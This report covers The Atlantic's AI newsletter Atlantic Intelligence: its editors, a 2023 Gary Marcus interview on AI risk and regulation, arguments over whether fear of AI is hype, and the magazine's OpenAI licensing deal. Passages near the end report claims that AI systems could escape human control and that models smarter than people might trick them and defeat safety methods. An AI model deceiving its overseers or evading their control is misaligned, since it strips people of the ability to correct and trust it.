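# Atlantic Intelligence, The Atlantic's newsletter on artificial intelligence

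## What the newsletter is, who makes it and how an issue works

Atlantic Intelligence is an email newsletter about artificial intelligence from The Atlantic, an American magazine founded in 1857. Emerson Collective, the company of the investor and philanthropist Laurene Powell Jobs, owns most of the magazine, and subscribers provide much of its income. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its partnership with the magazine in *Enhancing news in ChatGPT with The Atlantic*.

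The newsletter began in late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. The Atlantic presented it as an eight-week series of guidance from its own writers, whom it described as "leading thinkers on AI".

The exact date of the first issue is unclear. In December 2023 the newsletter carried an interview with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims. If that was one of the original eight issues, and they went out weekly, the series started no earlier than mid-October and should have finished by about mid-February 2024.

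The newsletter continued after the eight weeks ended. The blog Big Medium quotes a passage about TikTok that Damon Beres, the magazine's technology editor, wrote for Atlantic Intelligence. The post is undated, but the subject fits January 2025, when a US law took effect that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. That would put the issue roughly a year after those eight weeks.

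The Atlantic regularly publishes short newsletter series. Newsletterly's directory entry *The Atlantic Newsletters* lists them separately from the daily emails, in a category for writers to "explore topics in depth". One offers a weekly tip for a different time of day, and another covers 250 years of American history. Atlantic Intelligence seems to have started as a short series and become a longer-running newsletter. It is unclear how or when the magazine decided to continue it, how regularly it has come out since, and whether it still appears in late 2026.

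### Beres and Wong

Beres joined The Atlantic as a senior editor for technology coverage in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. According to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, he had earlier been a web writer at the New York news channel NY1, an associate editor at Reader's Digest and senior tech editor at The Huffington Post. At Mashable he ran editorial programming and then became executive editor. He later co-founded and edited OneZero, a technology publication on the blogging platform Medium, and came to The Atlantic from Unfinished Media, a new outlet about technology and society.

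Most of that is editing work for general readers, which fits a newsletter that explains AI to people outside the field. Beres's profile at the magazine also mentions a leave to write a book, *Easy Mode*. It is unclear who ran the newsletter during that leave. Matteo Wong, who also contributes to it, is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

The Atlantic promoted Wong, a reporter, to staff writer on AI in 2024, and his beat has since grown well beyond chatbots. Florida Politics AI's *From the Eddy*, a newsletter that follows AI policy, highlighted his reporting on the White House's action against the most powerful models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Wong wrote that for the magazine, and there is no sign that it appeared in an issue of Atlantic Intelligence. Most of what the two have published in The Atlantic likewise can't be assumed to be part of the newsletter just because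 their names are on it.

### Inside an issue

An issue opens with a note from an editor or writer, followed by a featured article from the magazine, further links and a short closing item. The note is the part written for the newsletter, and the one in the TikTok issue is a good example.

Big Medium reproduces a passage by Beres that almost certainly comes from the opening note. Beres starts by quoting someone else's claim that other apps had already offered endless feeds and used algorithms to learn what their users liked, but none had combined the two as well as TikTok. Beres then adds that every serious competitor copied the formula. Feeds like TikTok's now run inside Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, YouTube, X and even LinkedIn.

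After discussing social media, Beres turns to AI. He argues that people confuse AI in general with generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, and he blames the confusion on ChatGPT's hold over the public imagination. He writes that the AI programs with the widest influence were the ones "quietly whirring away in your pocket", such as the system that picks the next video. In his view, these were already affecting culture, business and, in TikTok's case, national security, while generative AI was "still a largely speculative endeavor".

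That last judgement made more sense in early 2025 than it does now, but the distinction behind it is still valid and is what the email adds to the article. A reader could finish a good article on TikTok and the internet without thinking of it as an article about AI, and Beres makes that connection in two paragraphs.

It is uncertain which article he was quoting. It may have been "The Internet Is TikTok Now", which Hana Kiros wrote for The Atlantic. Links I Would Gchat You's *#727*, an edition of another newsletter from around the time of TikTok's brief shutdown and return, recommended the piece and summarised its theme as the spread of endless video to every social site. That theme is very close to Beres's point, but nothing else connects the two. Big Medium quotes only one passage, so the issue's other links and closing item are also unknown.

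The note in each issue contains a complete argument, so readers can follow it without opening the linked articles. The Atlantic relies largely on subscriptions, and readers may need one to open those articles. The magazine usually posts issues on its website as well as emailing them. It is unclear whether the email itself has ever required a subscription.

### Other AI newsletters

GZERO AI, a weekly from the international-affairs outlet GZERO Media, launched in October 2023, at about the same time as Atlantic Intelligence. The two are useful to compare because both covered TikTok, and GZERO Media's *Is the TikTok threat really about AI* made nearly the same distinction as Beres.

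Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, told GZERO that TikTok's recommendation engine is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go this way, by playing against itself. Dai argued that ChatGPT creates things, while TikTok's system optimises for engagement and influence. On policy, the article reported that TikTok collects about as much data as any other social media app, and that experts considered another concern more serious. Those it consulted included Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a think tank with no connection to The Atlantic.

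GZERO explained more about how TikTok's AI works and what worried Washington. Beres cites no outside experts and barely explains the technology. He makes a broader claim of his own about what people should picture when they hear "AI", then leads into a longer piece. Two treatments of one story are a small sample, but the difference is roughly what one would expect between an international-affairs outlet and a magazine of essays and reporting.

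TIME also has an AI newsletter, *In the Loop*, which comes out twice a week. Its sample edition opens with the question of whether AI progress will bring utopia, apocalypse or something in between, and first presents the answer that the technology's boosters and investors would give.

MIT Technology Review's "Intro to AI" is a six-part email course, so its editor can plan every lesson before the first goes out. It resembles the original plan for Atlantic Intelligence, made in the autumn of 2023 for eight issues, more than what the newsletter became. Atlantic Intelligence later ran an issue on the TikTok ban, which nobody could have scheduled when the newsletter was planned.

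### The podcast

The Atlantic's name is also on a podcast about AI, Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, which is separate from the newsletter. Nicholas Thompson, the magazine's chief executive, hosts it and talks to one guest per episode about the ethical, economic and social effects of AI. MyPodcastData lists an episode of 4 December 2024 with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, on whether machines could be conscious. A week later the guest was Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The show was still releasing episodes in June 2026.

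The podcast's feed lists Atlantic Re:think as the author, and the show's page is in the sponsored section of the magazine's website. The page's address and the choice of host suggest that the podcast comes from the commercial side of the company, not the newsroom where Beres and Wong work. It is unclear who the sponsor is.

Although the podcast is sponsored, not all its guests are enthusiastic about AI. In another episode, Thompson interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field whose warnings about AI Atlantic Re:think describes as particularly dire. Thompson runs the business that sells the advertising and signs the contracts, so what he says on the podcast is not evidence of what the newsletter's editors think.

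## How the newsletter treats hype and risk

The interview with Gary Marcus is the fullest discussion of AI's dangers in any known issue of the newsletter. Beres (2023) opened *AI's 'Fog of War'* by admitting that he did not know how worried to be, then gave most of the issue to Marcus's answers. The header calls Atlantic Intelligence an eight-week series, so this was one of the original issues. Beres writes that Google released its Gemini model "this Wednesday", which dates the issue to within a few days of 6 December 2023.

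### The "Fog of War" issue

In March 2023 The Atlantic had published an article in which Marcus called the time "a moment of immense peril". He expected an "information-sphere disaster", with malicious people using large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, to spread falsehoods through armies of increasingly sophisticated bots. Marcus had also argued for regulation before the Senate. Beres points out that Marcus has himself founded AI companies and has explored launching another.

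Beres went back to him because, in the previous six weeks, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI oversight, OpenAI had gone through a leadership crisis, and Google had released Gemini to compete with OpenAI's GPT models.

Asked first how the March article had aged, Marcus said its main concerns still stood. Language models still "hallucinated", presenting false statements as true, and people kept emailing him examples from the latest models. He still expected deliberate misuse, because the systems "aren't smart enough to know when they're being abused", and he thought it reasonable to fear for the 2024 elections.

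He said the administration had done its best with the executive order, but that a president can't make law and the order had no real means of enforcement. He wanted a compulsory safety check before any large-scale release, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, followed by audits once a product was in use. Independent scientists would take part, much as they do in peer review.

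Beres then asked how anyone could write a law for a technology when nobody knows what form it will take. Marcus proposed leaving the details to a national agency, which could adjust its rules as it went, because the Senate can't hold a debate every time a company replaces a model. Scientists would find a criterion for identifying the most dangerous models, regulate those most heavily and revise the criterion over time. He also wanted a Cabinet-level AI office, though his many meetings in Washington had left him doubting that there was the political will to create one. He proposed a global body as well, inside the UN or independent of it, where countries would share information and keep databases of incidents.

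Beres's most sceptical question was to ask Marcus, who had written that the models might be reaching a plateau, what change he realistically expected. Marcus answered that Google had practically unlimited money and had still produced something not much better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He guessed that Google could have spent $40 billion on beating OpenAI but did not know what to spend it on. He did not see this as a reason to relax, because generative AI is only one kind of AI and scientific progress is uneven. In fifteen years, he said, the technology of 2023 would look like an old flip phone. He called GPT-4 a "dress rehearsal" for systems that would be able to reason and understand the world, and he wanted rules in place before those arrived.

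Finally, Beres asked whether generative AI was really more dangerous than existing AI, such as social-media algorithms that promote bad content or facial recognition that police misuse. Marcus said that it made many existing problems worse and made some new long-term ones possible. His reason was mostly technical. People could work out what many older systems were doing, or at least make an educated guess about whether they were biased. Nobody can reliably predict what a generative model will produce, and the companies were slow to share their data. The "fog of war" in the title refers to this uncertainty. Marcus had little patience for the quarrel over whether short-term or long-term risks matter more, which he compared to people who work on car accidents fighting with people trying to cure cancer.

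### Whether fear of AI is a form of hype

Beres spent only a few sentences of the introduction on his own doubt. Marcus and others had warned of catastrophe, but by December 2023 no total catastrophe had happened. Beres suggested that fears of existential risk (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) had perhaps become "their own kind of AI hype", understandable but unlikely to come true. He added that disaster might still be on its way, and cited his colleague Karen Hao on advanced models that could acquire dangerous abilities nobody expected. He wrote that his own opinions "seem to shift by the day."

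This argument starts by treating two warnings as one. The lines Beres quotes from Marcus's March article are about disinformation. The best-known warning about extinction came two months later, in a public statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, its signatories kept it to twenty-two words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Someone can accept either warning and reject the other. Judging the first means looking for fake accounts and false stories and trying to measure their effect on voters. The second depends on whether AI systems can become capable enough to escape human control, and on what they would then do. The 2024 US election passed without an obvious AI-made disaster, which is some evidence against Marcus's forecast but almost none against a warning about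 extinction.

The months without an AI catastrophe in 2023 were also too few to show much. If there were a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, the chance of getting from March to December without one would still be about 99 per cent. A reader who thought that estimate and no danger at all were equally likely should have lowered their confidence in the estimate from 50 per cent to about 49.8 per cent by the time Beres was writing. Even that overstates the effect, because people who worry about extinction mostly expect the danger to come from later and stronger systems.

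Calling a fear "hype" requires showing that it goes beyond the evidence, and the fact that nothing has happened yet does not show that. An unlikely danger can also deserve a lot of attention. Few people, for example, would board a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing.

Other critics question the warnings because of who is making them. When talk of extinction spread in 2023, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven asked AI experts why it was happening then. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, summarises his view as "AI doom follows AI hype". One of the people he spoke to, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, which is behind the messaging app Signal, compared the warnings to ghost stories. In a later essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University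 College Cork, finds it suspicious that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from the people building it. He argues that if the public accepts such systems as inevitable, it stops asking whether anyone should build them and leaves the future to a small group of technologists.

This is a better argument than the one from quiet months, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also calling it powerful. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the extinction statement. But more than a hundred professors also signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, and most of them had no model to sell. A company's motive to exaggerate is a reason to check its claim, but doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

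The argument from motive also fits the warnings of late 2026 less well, because it is hard to see them as a sales pitch. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), an edition of the Axios AM newsletter, ran reporting by Madison Mills, who talked to more than two dozen sources about unease at the top AI labs. She found that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Several thought their executives were out of touch with how serious the risks were, and some insiders wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

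Marcus doesn't fit the idea that fear of AI is hype, because he has a low opinion of the technology but thinks it can do great harm. He held both views before ChatGPT was released. In early November 2022, Fortune (2022) reported his worry that language models would let troll farms produce far more misinformation. He also worried that the models had absorbed human prejudice from their training data. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was more likely to associate Islam with violence, for example.

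The same pairing appears in Marcus's later work. His posts at Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, include one on what would happen if generative AI turned out to be a "dud" and another on systems that threaten "the fabric of society". In a post about military uses of AI, he wrote that GPT-4 played chess at about the level of the top programs of 1976, and that letting such systems run a war would be malpractice. He feared that people would trust a weak system with a job it could not do.

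Hype and risk can vary independently, at least where the risk is misuse or misplaced trust. A chatbot that gets facts wrong is still good enough for someone who wants to flood the internet with falsehoods, and may even suit them. Existential risk is different, because an AI system would need to be very capable to take control away from people. Marcus seems to accept this. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, a later interview by Hoffmann, he says that language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns". Yet he told Yascha Mounk on Mounk's podcast, The Good Fight, that superior AI may seriously threaten humanity when it eventually comes. His view of today's models makes him less worried about extinction for now, but no less worried about disinformation.

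Beres never asked Marcus whether fear of extinction was overblown, and Marcus never mentioned extinction in his answers. The issue went no further on the question than Beres's introduction, where he said his view changed from day to day. That was a fair account of the argument in 2023, but it gave little help in telling one fear from another to readers who had been promised help understanding AI.

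### Later issues and the magazine's own articles

The TikTok issue of early 2025 is the only known later issue relevant to the question. In it, Beres called generative AI "speculative" and gave more weight to the algorithms already in use. This nearly answered the last question he had asked Marcus just over a year earlier.

That is a change of emphasis, and it leans towards scepticism about generative AI. The known passage does not mention existential risk, so it does not show that Beres had settled his view on it. "Speculative" could mean that the technology's usefulness was unproven, that its dangers were, or both. Two issues are also too few to establish a trend.

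The Atlantic also published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), though there is no sign that it appeared in the newsletter. The article begins with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Soares doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around by then. The subheading describes voices like his as more panicked and "harder to dismiss", whereas Beres suggested in 2023 that such fears might be hype.

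The second article, *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, 2026), examines the industry's predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human thinking across many kinds of task. Less than two years earlier, the heads of the leading companies had all forecast AGI for around the late 2020s. By February 2026, The Atlantic reported, some expected very powerful systems by the end of the year, while others thought they would take a decade or more. Some suggested that AI had already passed AGI and that attention should move on to superintelligence. They disagreed partly because they defined the terms differently. Such wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust any one executive's date, but it doesn't show that little is happening.

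### Fable 5 and the evidence of 2026

In mid-2026, Beres returned to the mix of warning and selling, though on social media, not in the newsletter. He remarked on the mismatch between Anthropic's cheerful relaunch of Fable 5 and the company's messaging about safety. The US government had put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then lifted them, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fable and Mythos are back*, for Fortune, at the start of July. Kahn complained that Washington still had no transparent rules for future releases. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that, until Congress acts, American developers can have their flagship products suspended with little warning.

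That mismatch could mean that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, which would support the idea that fear is hype. It could also mean that the danger is real and Anthropic is too relaxed about it, which would count against that idea. A cheerful announcement is weak evidence for either reading, since a company might just be pleased to have its product back.

The reporting that Allen ran in November 2026 is better evidence. AI has become far more capable since Beres interviewed Marcus, without the plateau he thought possible. Mills's sources told her that the best systems' abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, and researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced ones. One researcher expected models smarter than people to trick them, which would defeat many current safety methods. The labs' internal models do not yet far surpass people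 in nearly every field, and the total catastrophe that Beres was looking for has not happened either. The lack of a catastrophe was weak evidence in December 2023 that fear of AI was hype. It is no stronger now, because it provides little information about systems more powerful than any yet built, and the labs are getting closer to building them.

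## How it covers AI companies, and The Atlantic's deal with OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, around the time Atlantic Intelligence was starting. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The directors had that power because OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* explains that the founders wanted to keep AI development free of the profit motive, but needed outside capital because the kind of AI they chose to build was so expensive.

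It is unclear whether any issue covered the crisis as it happened. In the Marcus interview, about three weeks later, Beres mentions it only as background, as one of his reasons to ask again how dangerous AI was. He treated the boardroom fight as a matter of public safety more than of business. After that, Marcus did most of the talking about companies, and little of what he said was flattering.

In the TikTok issue of early 2025, Beres wrote about the owners of video feeds. Meta and Google count as AI companies in that issue because of what Instagram and YouTube recommend, not because of their chatbots.

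The magazine has published much more about OpenAI than what is in those two issues. Wong (2025), in *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending*, argued that the company is great at getting what it wants, whether or not it answers to a nonprofit mission. The same month, The Atlantic ran an article adapted from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Hao wrote that shortly before the board fired Altman, he had seemed to be trying to bypass safety processes to save time. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told three directors that Altman was not the person to have a finger on the button for AGI. The directors already knew that Altman had not been open with them about several matters, including a breach of the company's safety procedures.

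A more recent example is Wong's 2026 article on the industry's AGI forecasts, "Do You Feel the AGI Yet?" Any of the three articles would have suited a newsletter issue built around a featured article, but there is no sign that any of them ran in one. The Atlantic already had a contract with OpenAI when they were published.

### The terms

On 29 May 2024 The Atlantic and Vox Media, which owns The Verge and New York magazine, announced separate deals with OpenAI. According to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI could train its models on each publisher's archive and use current articles to answer questions in ChatGPT. When an answer referred to an Atlantic story, ChatGPT would cite and link to it.

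Nicholas Thompson, the magazine's chief executive, gave more detail that July to Nilay Patel in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI could train on the magazine's articles for two years, for any model it built in that time. It would then have to destroy its copy of the articles, and Thompson expected it to build GPT-6 without them unless the two sides signed again.

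Patel raised a common complaint with him, that OpenAI would stop paying but keep a model that had already learned from the magazine. The clause addresses only part of this, because deleting the articles doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from them, and OpenAI could still sell that model. The magazine's real protection is that AI models become outdated quickly, which helps only if OpenAI still wants its articles for the next one.

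Thompson would not tell Patel how much OpenAI paid The Atlantic in return, but said the money was material to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025 and that nobody should count on it for 2026. Press Gazette, a journalism trade publication, notes reports from 2024 that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. News Corp, a far larger publisher, reportedly got more than $250 million over five years. The Atlantic's payment could be far from either figure.

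The magazine also received credits for OpenAI's technology, which its business and engineering staff used to build tools, including a browser extension that shows people related Atlantic stories while they read other sites. The Atlantic could report problems, such as bad links, directly to OpenAI, and it agreed to appear in a search product that OpenAI had not yet launched. OpenAI did not promise the magazine any particular number of visitors.

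In *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, published in The Atlantic on the day of the announcement, Beres reported limits on what ChatGPT could show. Anna Bross, the magazine's head of communications, told him that OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or long excerpts, and that what it displayed could not exceed "fair use", the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The fair use limit was uncertain, because publishers and AI companies were already fighting in court over what fair use allows.

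### After May 2026

The two years of training should have ended around the end of May 2026. It is unclear whether the companies renewed the deal, changed it or let it end. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public-relations firm's list updated on 26 November, still lists the deal as a multi-year agreement and mentions neither a renewal nor an end. This listing does not prove the deal is in force. Thompson tied the two years mainly to training, so the links and citations may have had a longer term.

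Future (2026), which publishes specialist news and lifestyle titles, announced the renewal of its own deal with OpenAI in a press release on 3 December. The lack of a similar announcement from The Atlantic is slight evidence against a renewal, but companies can also extend a contract without announcing it.

A new contract might well leave out training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is fading from the deals, which Rob Kelly logged. Within days of the announcement, Atlantic writer Charlie Warzel wrote that executives who had negotiated with OpenAI gave him the sense that it cared much less about training data than about real-time access to news sites for search (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2024). So the permission to train may have lapsed while Atlantic stories kept appearing in ChatGPT, though this is a guess.

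Thompson's remarks suggest that bargaining has become harder. About five years into the job, he said in Masters of Scale's *How to save a magazine* that publishers had less leverage than in the last round of negotiations, because AI companies now expected their own value to be practically infinite. The Atlantic had started using tools from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to block unwanted AI bots. He no longer thought one-off licence fees were the solution. He preferred arrangements in which a search engine shares revenue with publishers according to how much each contributed to an answer, or in which ChatGPT recognises a user's Atlantic subscription. None of the big AI companies had adopted such an arrangement yet.

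### "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI"

Beres's article is the best evidence of how the newsletter's editor thinks about AI companies. According to the article's web version, another Atlantic newsletter, One Story to Read Today, featured it, but there is no sign that Atlantic Intelligence did.

Beres's main comparison is with publishers' earlier dealings with technology platforms. Publishers need readers, and for years the obvious way to find them was to follow whatever Facebook or Google rewarded. Beres blames this for clickbait headlines and for articles that publishers padded to rank higher in Google's results.

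Sometimes the platforms paid publishers directly. In 2016 Facebook was paying BuzzFeed to use its new livestreaming service, on which BuzzFeed showed its staff putting rubber bands around a watermelon until it exploded. Facebook later lost interest in such partnerships. When Beres wrote, BuzzFeed was worth about 6 per cent of its 2016 valuation of $1.7 billion, while Facebook's parent, Meta, was worth about $1.2 trillion.

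Thompson replied, in comments Beres printed, that publishers like BuzzFeed had bet their businesses on Facebook Live, while The Atlantic would publish the same stories with or without OpenAI. This is a fair distinction, since BuzzFeed was making videos for Facebook and The Atlantic was licensing articles it would have published anyway. But it addresses only half of Beres's history. Publishers also wrote clickbait, without any contract, because it brought them readers. If ChatGPT became a large source of readers, publishers would have the same reason to write whatever it tends to quote.

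Beres thought the magazine was risking its reputation as well, because a chatbot might attribute invented ideas to Atlantic journalists and readers might not check. He also asked what it would mean for a journalism company to be "complicit" if generative AI ended up ruining the internet. Google's AI search summaries had recently included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza.

He conceded that the money was real and that publishers might help make the models more accurate. Bross told him that The Atlantic could report errors directly to OpenAI and that a link would let readers check the original. He also thought retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model base its answer on particular outside sources, might ease the worst worries about accuracy, and he had found Microsoft's Bing chatbot pretty good at summarising and citing. He still concluded that the path "may well be a dead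 end", because people had clear reasons not to trust what the models produced.

### Thompson and the staff

Thompson defends the deal by arguing that AI is coming whatever The Atlantic does. He told The Verge that the deal brought revenue, a possible source of readers and some influence over AI search while OpenAI was still designing it. He compared AI to a hurricane, saying a farmer might be tempted to get angry at it but would do better to work out which new crops to plant.

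Thompson had considered suing, as The New York Times had done. Patel, a former copyright lawyer, called the legal question a coin flip, and Thompson said he would have negotiated differently if he had thought The Times was almost certain to win or to lose. He also argued that signing helped The Times. US courts deciding on fair use consider how the copying affects the market for the original work. Willison (2024), in a post quoting the interview, explains that deals like this one help establish a market value for training content.

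Despite its deal with OpenAI, The Atlantic joined other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in February 2025. Press Gazette reports that the complaint lists 4,000 articles and that the publishers have won the first round.

The argument about money has held up fairly well, at least by Thompson's account. *The Atlantic's "Deal with the Devil" Carries a Warning for Every Leader*, published by avisainewsletter, quotes him as saying that the price of training data had since gone "way down" and that, looking back, he would have signed with every AI company. The argument about influence looks weaker. Thompson told The Verge that OpenAI fixed problems the magazine pointed out, but in the later Masters of Scale interview he said that AI companies and publishers still had no arrangement that worked for both.

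The staff's first complaint was that nobody had told them what was in the contract. In the NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI*, union members from the editorial staff and the business and technology staff said they had learned about the deal largely from outside sources. When they asked for the terms, the two companies referred them to the same outside reporting.

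Later in 2024, the magazine's journalists wrote to Thompson and Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor in chief. Dupré, in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI*, quotes their complaint that ChatGPT was inventing links to partner publications, "including our own", and sending people to sites that had rewritten the magazine's reporting instead of to the original. They also objected to OpenAI's demand for reporters' notes and interview memos in the Times lawsuit. They accepted that AI might have a place at The Atlantic, but wanted a say in how it affected their work and a "meaningful proposal on AI" in contract talks.

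The complaint about links bears directly on Thompson's case, since he listed readers and influence among the benefits to the magazine. The demand for a say is a separate issue, because even a deal that is good for The Atlantic's finances can be one its writers should have heard about before the public did. Thompson now seems to agree in part, as he told avisainewsletter's source that he wished he had introduced the deal differently.

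Patel pointed out that staff hadn't protested when publishers licensed their work to Apple News. He suggested that money could not settle a moral objection to companies that had taken the work first and might put the writers out of a job. Thompson agreed. He had felt violated when he learned that Meta had trained its Llama model on a pirated copy of his own book about the Cold War, but he said that as chief executive he had to set that feeling aside.

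### Testing the editorial firewall

The Atlantic has an editorial firewall, a rule that its business side does not direct its journalism. In "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI," Beres wrote that the magazine's journalists do not answer to Thompson and that its business deals do not affect what they write, including that article. In October 2025 Thompson told Molloy, in *Running on AI*, that he had no idea what the magazine would publish that day. He said it could run an article about how bad a chief executive he was, and that Goldberg never had to worry about being told to flatter a business partner.

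The Atlantic (2024) made a similar promise in its own announcement of the deal, saying that the editorial team would have no part in Atlantic Labs, the experimental site where the product team would try out OpenAI's technology, and that the magazine was not using AI to create its journalism. OpenAI published nearly the same text without the two sentences that said this. OpenAI may have cut them, or The Atlantic may have added them later.

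Harper's Magazine (2024), a rival, put The Atlantic's logo on its October cover below those of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, and said The Atlantic was now in effect "a tool of OpenAI". It complained that the deal gave ChatGPT "unfettered access" to The Atlantic's words. That overstates the terms as Thompson and Bross described them, and a licence to use articles does not in itself give OpenAI control over what they say.

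Beres's article is good evidence that the firewall works. The magazine published its technology editor's comparison of its new partner to the devil on the day the deal was announced. Beres also quoted a recent Atlantic essay by Jessica Lessin, who heads the technology publication The Information, saying that publishers should "have the integrity to say no". Thompson later recalled "all these stories that are kind of attacking our deal". Hao's and Wong's articles a year later suggest that the criticism continued after the initial anger had passed.

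But an editor could drop a story idea because OpenAI helps pay for the newsroom, perhaps without noticing, and the published articles wouldn't show it. The announcement was also unusually visible, so silence from the technology desk would have looked bad. Writers who resent the deal could even be harder on OpenAI than on its competitors. A better test would compare how the magazine's coverage of OpenAI changed after May 2024 with how its coverage of Google and Anthropic changed over the same period. Even then, the November 2023 crisis and OpenAI's growth would make the comparison difficult.

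Disclosure is easier to check, at least in principle. Axios disclosed its own deal with OpenAI in a notice in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), telling readers that OpenAI can use part of Axios' archive, provides Axios with AI tools and helps pay for its expansion into new cities.

It is unclear whether Atlantic Intelligence does anything similar. The Marcus issue came out almost six months before the deal, so there was nothing to disclose. The TikTok issue came out afterwards and mentions ChatGPT, but the one passage available is not about OpenAI's business, and a disclosure could have appeared elsewhere in the email. If an issue's opening note is about OpenAI, the disclosure should appear there and not only in the linked article, because many readers will read only the note.
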